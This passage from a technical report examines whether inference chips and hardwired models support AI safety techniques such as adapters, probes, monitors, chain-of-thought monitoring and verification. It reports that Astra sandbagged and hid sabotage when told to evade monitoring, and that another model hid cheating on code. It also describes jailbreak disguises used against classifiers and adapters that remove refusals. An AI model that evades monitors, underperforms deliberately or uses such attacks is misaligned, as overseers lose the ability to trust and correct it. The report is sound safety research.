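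Chong and colleagues compare their CHIPSMORE design with seven earlier accelerators that compute in or near memory, and list only one of the seven as supporting LoRA adapters. Some of the other six may still let an owner rewrite the main weights, which would achieve the same result less conveniently.

### Learning from forward passes alone

MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), avoids the backward pass altogether. It chooses a random direction z in the space of trainable weights θ and shifts θ a tiny distance ε along z, then the same distance the opposite way. Comparing the model's error L at the two points gives a slope:

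slope = (L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)) ÷ 2ε

The method then moves θ a small step downhill along z. It needs no transposed weights or stored activations, and θ can consist entirely of adapter weights, so a hardwired chip with writable adapters could in principle run it.

Two forward passes take 4N operations per token, about the same as training an adapter the usual way, but they provide much less information. A backward pass finds the slope of the loss for every trainable weight, while MeZO finds it along one random direction, so MeZO generally needs many more steps. If a correction took 10,000 steps, each using 16 examples of 500 tokens, the chip would have to process 160 million tokens across both passes. One HC1 would need 2.6 hours if it could read text as fast as it writes it, at 17,000 tokens per second.

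The chip would also have to output the probability it assigned to each correct token, because the error is calculated from those probabilities. Neither Bajic nor The Next Platform says whether the HC1 can do this. Rounding inside the chip might also hide the small difference between the two errors.

A datacenter operator with GPUs has little reason to use MeZO on a hardwired chip. The method would be more useful on a private device that must learn from its owner's data without sending it elsewhere.

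### How far is this a safety technique?

The papers discussed above present test-time training mainly as a way to give models longer memories, and they provide little direct evidence about safety. The case for using it as a safety technique depends on related work.

One argument for chips that support training is that companies need to respond quickly when users discover a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested a way to do this in *Rapid Response* (2024). After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, they generated similar attacks and trained a classifier to block them. Attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often, and attacks from a separate, less similar set less than 1/15 as often. This is good evidence that rapid adaptation works. It is only weak evidence that the main chip has to support training, because the classifier was a separate model that a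 company could run on a GPU beside any chip.

Gradients also help researchers find out why a model behaved as it did. If g is the gradient of some output score with respect to an activation vector h, then replacing h with h′ changes the score by approximately:

g · (h′ − h)

One backward pass gives the gradient g for every layer and token, so researchers can estimate which parts of the model mattered without rerunning it for each part. This gradient-based attribution needs the same transposed multiplications as adapter training. On a forward-only chip, researchers would have to change one part at a time and rerun the model, which means 1,024 extra runs to test every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B. The chip would also have to let them edit its activations. Researchers could instead replay the text through a copy of the model on a GPU, so forward-only chips need not hinder research. But attribution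 during a live conversation would take more computation.

The main argument against test-time training is that the model in use is no longer the one its developer evaluated. Ordinary fine-tuning shows that such changes can weaken safety. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on common, harmless datasets also weakened its safeguards, though less severely. Monitoring can also fail, as in Duan's tests, where about one in seven probes became unusable after an adapter changed the model.

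This objection applies much more strongly to lasting changes than to fast weights. Loo and colleagues reset their fast weights at the start of each text, so nothing the model learns from one user's text carries over to the next. A KV cache also changes with every conversation, and developers already test models that way. They can also test a model with its update rule running, and recreate a suspicious state by replaying the same text. If updates persist between conversations, however, an attacker could plant text that corrupts the model for everyone who uses it later.

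Companies that want quick safety fixes can get most of the benefit of learning on the inference chip by training an adapter or filter on separate hardware and testing it before release. Learning on the chip would be faster, but partly because it skips the test.

### Patching a hardwired model

Suppose a company discovers a serious flaw after installing thousands of hardwired chips. An outside filter is usually the quickest fix. It can block known attacks or dangerous answers, but it cannot make the model reason better, and it will sometimes block harmless requests. An adapter can change the model's own behaviour, such as how it responds to a certain kind of request.

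An adapter probably has enough capacity for a narrow fix. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that memorizing text takes around 1 bit per token. At those rates, an adapter with 42 million weights could memorize about 84 million tokens, far more than a company would need to teach a model to refuse one type of request.

An adapter cannot erase what the main weights contain. If those weights contain the knowledge needed to make a weapon, an adapter can make the model refuse to share it, but the knowledge is still on the chip, and anyone who removes the adapter may be able to recover it.

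| Flaw | What could fix it on a hardwired chip |
|---|---|
| A new jailbreak | A filter immediately, then perhaps an adapter |
| A bad habit or bias in a narrow area | An adapter |
| Dangerous knowledge in the weights | A filter or adapter can suppress it; removing it takes a new chip |
| A large gap in knowledge or ability | A new chip, if the gap exceeds what an adapter can learn |
| A fault in a fixed circuit | A software workaround if one exists; otherwise a new chip |

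In a datacenter, every prompt and answer passes through the operator's systems. If the model has a flaw, the operator can add a filter, load a new adapter on all its chips, send risky requests to GPUs, or switch the chips off while it waits for replacements, which Taalas says take two months to make. The flaw would then mostly cause extra expense and lost capacity.

Consumer devices are harder to fix. *AI baked into silicon*, a blog essay about Taalas, compares hardwired chips to models that anyone can download, because the maker cannot log how people use them, withdraw access or push an update. But if a chip has writable adapters, the maker could update it by sending a new adapter over the internet. The owner could still keep the device offline or decline the update, and a filter on the device would have to fit in its limited memory.

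Attackers could also use the adapter memory to load an adapter that removes the model's refusals. According to the essay, a method for tampering with this memory would spread once somebody found it. A manufacturer could make tampering harder by having the chip accept only adapters with a valid digital signature, but that would also prevent owners from making their own changes. Each attacker would still need a physical chip, whereas anyone can copy a downloaded model for free.

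Permanent weights also look most commercially attractive in consumer devices. Wang and colleagues designed ROMA for such devices and expect manufacturers to go years between updates to the main model. The essay also argues that hardwired chips make more sense in consumer products than at the frontier, where new models arrive about every six months. It therefore calls for thorough safety testing before a manufacturer puts a model into millions of chips. It suggests that small, cheap chips would probably be of little help to someone making a biological weapon, but that a few thousand of them could run a disinformation campaign. The manufacturer would have no reliable way to recall the devices once they were in private hands.

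## Would recurrent or deliberately interpretable models run badly on these chips?

Some researchers would rather change the architecture than correct a transformer with adapters and filters. How well an inference chip runs the resulting model depends on what they change. State-space and linear-attention models, such as Mamba, carry a fixed-size state from token to token in place of a growing KV cache. Looped models run each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. Weight-sparse transformers, which OpenAI trained to be easier to understand, have almost all their weights set to zero.

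### Models with a fixed-size state

Ordinary attention stores a key k and a value v for every token. Linear attention instead adds the product of the two to a single matrix S, and reads S with the query q:

new S = S + vkᵀ

output = Sq

If keys and values have 128 numbers each, as in Llama 3.1 8B, S has 16,384 numbers for each set of keys and values. A KV cache reaches that size after 64 tokens and keeps growing, while S stays the same size however long the text gets.

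Mamba uses a similar update. *LowRank-SSM* (2026) writes it as:

new h = Āh + B̄x

output = Ch + Dx

Here x is the layer's input and h is the state. Ā sets how quickly the old state fades, and B̄ sets how much of the new token is added to it. Mamba recalculates both for every token, so it can learn to keep a name in the state and leave out a filler word.

A fixed-size state has to discard information as the text grows, so many developers build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. The table compares memory per user at 16 bits. Mamba-2 2.7B has 64 layers, each with a state of 5,120 × 128 numbers. The hybrid is a hypothetical version of Llama 3.1 8B with full attention in 8 of its 32 layers, and its figures leave out the small fixed state of the other 24.

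| Length of text | Llama 3.1 8B | Hybrid | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 tokens | 84 MB | 21 MB | 84 MB |
| 4,096 tokens | 537 MB | 134 MB | 84 MB |
| 100,000 tokens | 13.1 GB | 3.3 GB | 84 MB |

At 100,000 tokens, one user's Llama cache would fill 27 Groq 3 LPUs, while a single LPU could hold the Mamba-2 states for five users. The comparison somewhat favors Mamba-2, because that model is only a third of Llama's size. Even so, chips with little SRAM should suit recurrent models well, at least for long texts; below 640 tokens, Mamba-2's state is larger than Llama's cache.

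Most of Mamba-2's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which any AI accelerator can do. About 95% of the model's weights are in two large matrices per layer. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists long sums, element-by-element operations and the state update as steps that need different circuits. Programmable chips already have such circuits. *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (2026) describes running five Mamba-2 models on a Google TPU and an NVIDIA GPU from the same source code.

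Memory bandwidth limits decoding in recurrent models, as it does in transformers. *LowRank-SSM* attributes the delay to the weights, and *Campaign Diagrams* (2026) attributes it to the state. Both can be right, depending on the batch size. At each decoding step, the chip reads Mamba-2's 5.4 gigabytes of weights once for the whole batch, but it reads and rewrites 84 megabytes of state for every user. The state therefore accounts for more memory traffic than the weights once the batch exceeds 32 users.

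Keeping the state on the chip removes that traffic. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) does this for Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. It reports 4.5 times lower latency than a GPU when serving one user, and uses less than 10 watts. Model designers can also work around the bottleneck. One variant of *Mamba-3* (2026) uses the idle arithmetic units to do more work per token, with little effect on decoding time.

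Some inference chips may lack the numerical precision that recurrent models need. A recurrent model updates its state thousands of times, and low precision can round away small changes, as it does in training. A chip limited to 4-bit and 8-bit numbers might handle the large matrix multiplications well but still make the state inaccurate.

Taalas could presumably hardwire a Mamba model as it did Llama, and the chip's small SRAM would then no longer limit the length of the text.

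Nobody seems to have published a count of hybrids among 2026 models, and the leading closed labs rarely disclose their architectures. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator* says that fixed-state layers are increasingly replacing attention in production models. It cites Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. A chip designer who left out support for such layers would exclude models that customers already use.

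### Looped models

A looped model needs almost nothing new from a chip. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs each token through them twice. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, explains that this takes about as much arithmetic as 44 separate layers but only half the memory for weights. The KV cache is still as large as it would be with 44 layers, because each layer produces different keys and values on each pass. Looping Llama 3.1 8B twice would increase its cache to 26 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens.

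The general formula for depth is:

effective depth = layers used once + passes × layers in the loop

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, from ByteDance, makes four passes through 48 layers, for an effective depth of 192.

Looping is most attractive on chips where storing weights takes up a lot of area. On a GPU, looping saves memory capacity but little bandwidth, because the GPU has to fetch a large block's weights again on every pass. A hardwired chip devotes most of its area to weights, so looping would give it a deeper model in the same area. The designer would have to add a path from the last looped layer back to the first and more SRAM for the cache. Each token would also take longer.

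Some looped models choose the number of passes separately for each token, which is harder to support. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, note that the serving program vLLM cannot vary the number of passes by token for the looped model Ouro, so every token goes through every pass. That limit is in the software, whereas on Groq's LPU the difficulty would be that the compiler fixes the schedule before the run.

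Estimates of how much computing power looping saves vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a more careful comparison, which held compute per token, total weights and cache size roughly equal. In that comparison, looping reduced the training compute needed to reach a given accuracy by an estimated 6.8% to 18%.

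### Weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in an ordinary transformer is connected to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training models with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

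The models learned only Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of a dense model with the same overall accuracy.

Some of these circuits were small enough to understand completely. In the circuit that closes a string, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. This circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the text, which suggested that a very long list would confuse it. The researchers tested this and found that such lists confused both it and dense models of similar ability.

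A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, for both training and inference. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

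Part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. A GPU's fastest circuits multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. On an H100, these circuits reach about 989 trillion operations per second, and the more flexible ones reach about 60 trillion. Skipping the zeros on the flexible circuits should therefore be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%.

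They argue that a chip designed for sparse models would not close the gap, because the wiring needed to carry any weight to any multiplier would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. This is convincing for a programmable chip but applies less well to a hardwired one, which needs only the connections its model uses. In the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, each weight is a wire, so a zero could simply be a missing wire. The HC1 would probably gain less, since it stores each weight in a transistor. The least flexible chips might therefore be the cheapest place to run an unusually transparent model, although nobody appears to have tried it and long, irregular wires could use up some of the savings.

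Training would still be a larger obstacle to the wide use of weight-sparse models than inference chips. Determining which weights to keep currently requires dense calculations on GPUs, even if almost all the weights in the finished model are zero.

Gao and colleagues suggest a more practical use for sparse models, which is to help researchers understand dense ones. They trained small sparse models together with "bridges" that translate activations between the sparse model and a dense one. By changing one interpretable activation in the sparse model and translating the change, they could make the dense model more likely to produce a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A lab could do this research on GPUs, but to use the results on a production chip, it would need to read and edit activations there, as probes and steering also require.

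### Etched's change of position

Etched made the most explicit bet against recurrent models in 2024, when it announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer architecture built in. The company acknowledged that Sohu could not run recurrent networks, and that if state-space models or another new design replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless."

Etched reasoned that flexible chips waste silicon. It calculated that only 3.3% of an H100's transistors are in the circuits that multiply matrices. A chip that ran one kind of model could drop most of the control logic and fit many more multipliers. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would do the work of 160 H100s. But the 3.3% figure exaggerates the possible gain, because the other transistors include memory and data paths that a transformer chip also needs.

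Two years later, the company and its backers described a system that was not limited to transformers. Sequoia's *Partnering with Etched* says it excels on alternative architectures "like Mamba". The company's August announcement, published in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026), says its clusters are already running non-transformer designs. *Etched* (Hamid, 2026), another investor's account, says the original bet on transformers "expanded to inference more broadly." In the trade press, however, Schilling's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* (June 2026) still presented the product as the transformer architecture cast in silicon.

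Etched has not explained what changed in the hardware. It may have redesigned the chip to be more general. Sequoia says the company sent its first-generation chip for manufacture in 2026, which left time for a redesign after the 2024 Sohu announcement. The advantages Etched now advertises, low-voltage arithmetic and memory shared across a cluster, don't depend on the model being a transformer. The 2024 design may also have been more flexible than its marketing suggested. The Sohu announcement promised that customers could write custom transformer layers, which implies some programmability.

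None of these sources gives a speed for Mamba, and all of the 2026 claims come from the company or its investors. A chip that "runs" a model might process its large matrices quickly but its state updates slowly. Still, Etched dropped its transformer-only pitch before delivering any racks, despite strong commercial reasons to keep it.

### Why hidden recurrence worries safety researchers

According to one widely supported argument, some alternative architectures would be harmful because they would let models reason without writing anything down. This would be a drawback of having a wider choice of architectures, which has so far looked like a benefit for safety.

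Current reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI (2025) says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading labs and institutes, explains why the method works and why it might stop working.

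The argument rests on the direction in which information flows. In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers and tokens to later ones. It can move from a late layer back to an early one only when the model writes a token and reads it again. Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 layers' worth of steps, each depending on the one before. A model with 32 layers would have to run at least 32 times, writing at least 31 tokens along the way, so some of the reasoning has to pass through the text.

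Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually read this text, because models learn from human writing. They do not claim that the text is complete. A model may leave out incriminating reasoning, and a harmful act that takes little thought may leave no trace. But a model that could do all its hard thinking internally would not need to write any of it down. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh this before adopting a new architecture.

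The designs differ a great deal in how far they weaken this safeguard:

- Mamba and linear attention mostly preserve it. Each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, never to an earlier layer. The update is also linear in the state, which is why a chip can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so a long text adds little hidden step-by-step reasoning.
- Older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token. Their hidden chain of steps grows with the text.
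- Looped models send a late layer's output back to an early one without writing a token. With four passes through 32 layers, the 1,000-step calculation would need only 7 written tokens. The number of passes limits the effect.
- Some experimental models feed the last layer's output into the first layer at the next token. Raschka describes one, the Full-bandwidth transformer, which opens a hidden path that can be as long as the text.

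Test-time training can also send information from a model's output back to its earlier layers without it appearing as text. TTT-E2E does this by using errors measured at the output to change weights in those layers. These updates happen only about once every 1,000 tokens, but a safety case for learning on the chip would have to account for them.

### The argument over Astra

This became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looped part of its architecture. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

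Raschka points out that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, and that looping only adds computation before each token. Kahn's claim that a looped model's only output in words is its final answer is therefore wrong as a general description.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming more fragile, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. OpenAI had not confirmed the looping when Raschka wrote about it that month, and Wang and colleagues still called it speculation in October.

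Pachocki's reply is good as far as it goes, because the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on how much it can compute between written tokens. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and perhaps a little easier. A lab could reach the same hidden depth without recurrence by building a transformer with more layers.

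But the number of passes is easier to increase than the number of layers. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in the post, worries that the number could be set low at first and raised later. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, was trained with an average of 32 passes and can run with 64. Larger models have so far used fewer, and according to the post, the largest published looped model, with 20 billion weights, makes only two. This suggests that making many passes may not be worthwhile. The post also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors. Looping the same layers would probably help it less than adding new ones.

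Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor. Before its release, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in the chain of thought and does not attribute the increased difficulty of monitoring to architecture. Raschka thinks more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes.

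### Do extra loops make a model harder to monitor?

Wang and colleagues tested this directly by running Ouro models with 4, 6 and 8 passes on eight tasks, with a hint in each prompt. In five tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account. A monitor then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

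Their score allows for questions the model could have answered anyway:

share due to the hint = (accuracy with hint − accuracy without) ÷ accuracy with hint

monitorability = share of correct answers flagged ÷ share due to the hint, up to a maximum of 1

For example, if a hint raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, at least half of the correct answers depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers then scores 0.6.

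When the prompt told the smaller Ouro model to conceal the hint, extra passes reduced monitorability on three tasks.

| Task | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no comparable decline in what the chain of thought revealed. Looped models also weren't systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although that comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their training.

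The falls in the table are large enough to take seriously, but they come from a model with 1.4 billion weights running at twice the number of passes it was trained for. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that Ouro's basic versions predict text best after three or four passes and get worse after that. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on their tasks mostly held up at eight passes, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the falls. The lack of training at eight passes could still have changed how the model writes about its reasoning.

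Looping also makes it possible to inspect the model's state after each pass. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that every pass ends at the same point in the network, so the model's output matrix can translate each of these states into a predicted token. In six of the eight models they examined, 76% to 89% of token predictions had settled after the first pass. Huginn, by contrast, often changed its prediction over many passes. The tokens that change late may matter most to a monitor, and a predicted token is much less informative than a written explanation.

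For a model with Llama 3.1 8B's width and vocabulary, decoding one extra pass would take about a billion operations, or a fifteenth of an ordinary forward pass. A linear probe at the same point would need far fewer operations. Either way, the chip would have to give access to the activations at the end of each pass.

Training can restore some of the lost monitorability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing chains of thought that carry more information about their final output. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made it harder to monitor. On a set of science questions, their method then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. In another test, a model had learned to hide its cheating on programming problems. The method raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from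 1.4% to 37.4%, with few false alarms.

These were ordinary transformers, and the method encourages a model to write down its reasoning but doesn't make doing so necessary. Models may also be coming to need written reasoning less. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Nanda that Astra can solve complex reasoning problems without writing down any reasoning.

### Could hardware keep reasoning in words?

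If hidden recurrence is dangerous, chips that run only ordinary transformers would offer chain-of-thought monitoring weak protection at best. The Sohu chip that Etched described in 2024 would have excluded Mamba, which poses little threat to written reasoning, but it might well have run looped transformers, which use the same kinds of layers as ordinary ones. Inference chips could even encourage looping, because it reduces weight storage, which is most expensive in SRAM-based and hardwired designs.

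Greenblatt worries that the number of passes a model makes could be turned up, and a hardwired chip could prevent this more reliably than a GPU. On a GPU, an operator may be able to add passes by changing a setting. A designer could build the number of passes into a hardwired chip's control circuits, and nobody could then increase it without making a new chip. That limit would apply to every copy of the chip, including those in private hands, but a lab that wanted deeper hidden reasoning could still run another version of the model on its GPUs.

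## Which safety techniques become cheaper on inference chips?

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of any safety technique that only runs a language model in the ordinary way. For example, a second model can read the first one's answers or chain of thought, several such monitors can vote, and a tester can sample thousands of answers to look for rare failures. All of these work on a chip that exposes only text.

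Suppose a company spends $100 running its main model on GPUs and another $10 on a model that monitors the output. If it moves the monitor to a chip that runs models at a fifth of the cost, monitoring costs $2, or 2% of the main model's bill. The company could also run five monitors for the original $10. If it moves both models, the main model costs $20 and the monitor $2, so monitoring again costs a tenth as much as the main model. But if it moves only the main model, the $10 monitor costs half as much as the main model and becomes an obvious place to cut costs.

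An HC1 might itself serve as a monitor. Its model, Llama 3.1 8B, is about the size of the language-model monitors that McKenzie and colleagues compared with probes, and an adapter could specialize it for the job. But the model is fixed in the chip, and monitors improve quickly. In Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation one classifier needed to a third by building it on a newer model and improving how they ran it. A company whose chips had the old model built in would have missed much of that reduction.

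### Testing for rare failures

If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in k independent tests is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A tester needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in every 10,000. One HC1 could generate them in half an hour if each were 1,000 tokens long. A second model would have to read them all, and inference chips make that cheaper too.

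On a hardwired chip, though, these tests come too late to change the main weights, so any test meant to inform changes to those weights has to run on other hardware first. Programmable inference chips don't have this problem.

Cheap sampling also helps attackers, such as someone with a jailbreak that works once in 10,000 tries. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that repeated sampling and larger ensembles can get more capability out of a model without extra training. A test that samples each answer once may therefore underestimate what a user who can afford many samples can get from the model.

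### What text monitors cost, and what they miss

Anthropic has published costs for four generations of its classifiers. The first three read only text. The table lists costs relative to the first system, which is set at 100. The third column shows what each system would cost if its language models ran on chips five times cheaper.

| System | Reported cost | Cost on cheaper chips | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
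|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 20 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 30 | 8.9 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a language model for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 |

Adding the probe cut the system's cost by a factor of eight, which is more than the cheaper chip would save. Even on that chip, the best text-only system would cost more than the system with a probe does now. The last column is less conclusive, because attackers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious weaknesses in the four systems.

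The first system failed partly because each classifier checked only half of the conversation. Attackers scattered a forbidden question through a block of code and had the model reassemble the question, or told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The answer looked harmless to a classifier that didn't have the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, but another reduced it only to 49%, and attackers may find disguises that weaken the model less.

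Kramár and colleagues at Google compared their selected probe with two versions of Gemini used as text monitors. The monitors read the prompt and classified whether the user was asking for help with a cyberattack.

| Type of prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in very long texts: missed | 6.1% | 55.4% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks: missed | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
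| Attacks that build up over several turns: missed | 13.5% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| New attacks disguised as stories: missed | 20.7% | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| Harmless security questions: false alarms | 14.1% | 25.5% | 6.7% |

The probe did best on long texts and known jailbreaks, and Flash did best on gradual attacks and new disguises. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the Gemini models tested, was hardly better than the probe at anything and missed more than half the attacks in long texts.

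Cheap inference would let a company replace a small monitor with a larger one, but that doesn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest model tested, raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more attacks in every category. Kramár and colleagues allowed it very little reasoning, so it might do better with more.

Running several text monitors also helps less when they miss the same attacks. Three monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two text classifiers helped only modestly, while combining one with a probe helped substantially. The two text classifiers also agreed more closely with each other than with the probe about which attacks looked suspicious. A company that replaced its probe with more text monitors would therefore lose a check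 that makes different mistakes. Monitors that read a chain of thought also depend on the model continuing to reason in words.

### Chips that cannot train

The lack of a backward pass makes some safety research harder, but some governance researchers consider it an advantage. An international agreement might ban large training runs while allowing countries to keep using existing models. Inspectors would need to know what each country's chips were doing, and chips that could only run models would need much less monitoring.

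In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend early work on inference-only chips. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of powerful AI. They estimate that designing and testing such a chip would take at least two years, and that mass production would take more time after that.

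Scher and Thiergart want chips that are practically useless for training, which is a much stricter requirement than being optimized for inference. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that Groq's chips and Etched's Sohu would probably be inefficient at training a model from scratch, if they could do it at all, but that a determined government might still manage it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it could send the missing operations to other chips or approximate them. Future training methods might also be designed around what the chips can do, for example by using only forward passes. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about domestic regulation, because companies have fewer resources than governments and more reason to obey the law.

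A hardwired chip comes closer to what they want, because nobody can train a new model on it from scratch. But the owner of an HC1 could still load an adapter or use the chip's output as training data for another model on GPUs.

Access to other hardware is a problem for any version of the proposal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on how chips are used cover only the chips inspectors know about, so a country could do forbidden work in a secret data centre. It adds that running a model can itself be dangerous if the model can do restricted research. Ansari makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations but takes no account in that threshold of how much computation the model uses afterwards.

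Governments may not need special chips to separate training from inference. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing power between the two among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that outside measurements such as power use would be enough, since a government could disguise training by running it 20% slower. They prefer to limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 ordinary chips. The gradients that training shares between groups need far more bandwidth than the text sent during inference. The limit might also block permitted uses such as video.

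Another option is to put the restriction in a separate security processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one that would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforce rules that authorized parties could update. The paper estimates that new chips with this processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that work on the idea has stalled.

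Probes and steering need only forward passes, so a government that wanted to prevent training would have no reason to block them as well.

### Checking which model produced an answer

A regulator or customer may want to confirm that a company ran the model it claims to have run. The obvious check is to run the same input again and compare. On GPUs this often fails, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order in which they add:

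(a + b) + c ≠ a + (b + c)

The order can change with the number of users in the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its top-scoring token.

Groq's LPU may solve this problem, because its compiler's fixed schedule should also fix the order of the additions. The trade publication ServeTheHome calls the LPU a "fully deterministic chip", though NVIDIA uses "deterministic" mainly to mean predictable timing. When GPUs handle attention, the answer also depends on the GPUs' rounding.

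Ordinary GPUs can produce repeatable results too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from unmodified serving software by keeping five things the same: the type of GPU, the exact weights, the division of work between GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were a few routines for quantized models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and it matched every bit in tests on a small model, so an inspector might not need the same hardware. In *LLM-42* (2026), the serving software generates tokens at full speed, replays them in a fixed order, and backs up if the results differ.

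Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates small rounding differences. Serving software usually picks each token by adding random noise to the model's scores:

chosen token = the token with the highest (score + temperature × noise)

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If the company and the inspector use the same random seed, they get the same noise, so they should nearly always pick the same token. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When two tokens differ, the inspector measures how far the company's token fell short of the expected one. With 300 tokens, this measurement almost perfectly distinguished a model from its 4-bit version.

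An inspector who used the original Llama 3.1 8B as a reference would probably conclude that an HC1 was running the wrong model, because the chip's weights are rounded to 3 or 6 bits. Taalas would have to give the inspector the rounded weights. Because the model is hardwired, a company can't secretly load a different one, although it could load an undeclared adapter.

An inspector needs to check only a small sample. By the formula for rare failures, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96% chance of catching a company that falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 server processors could recheck 3,200 records a day.

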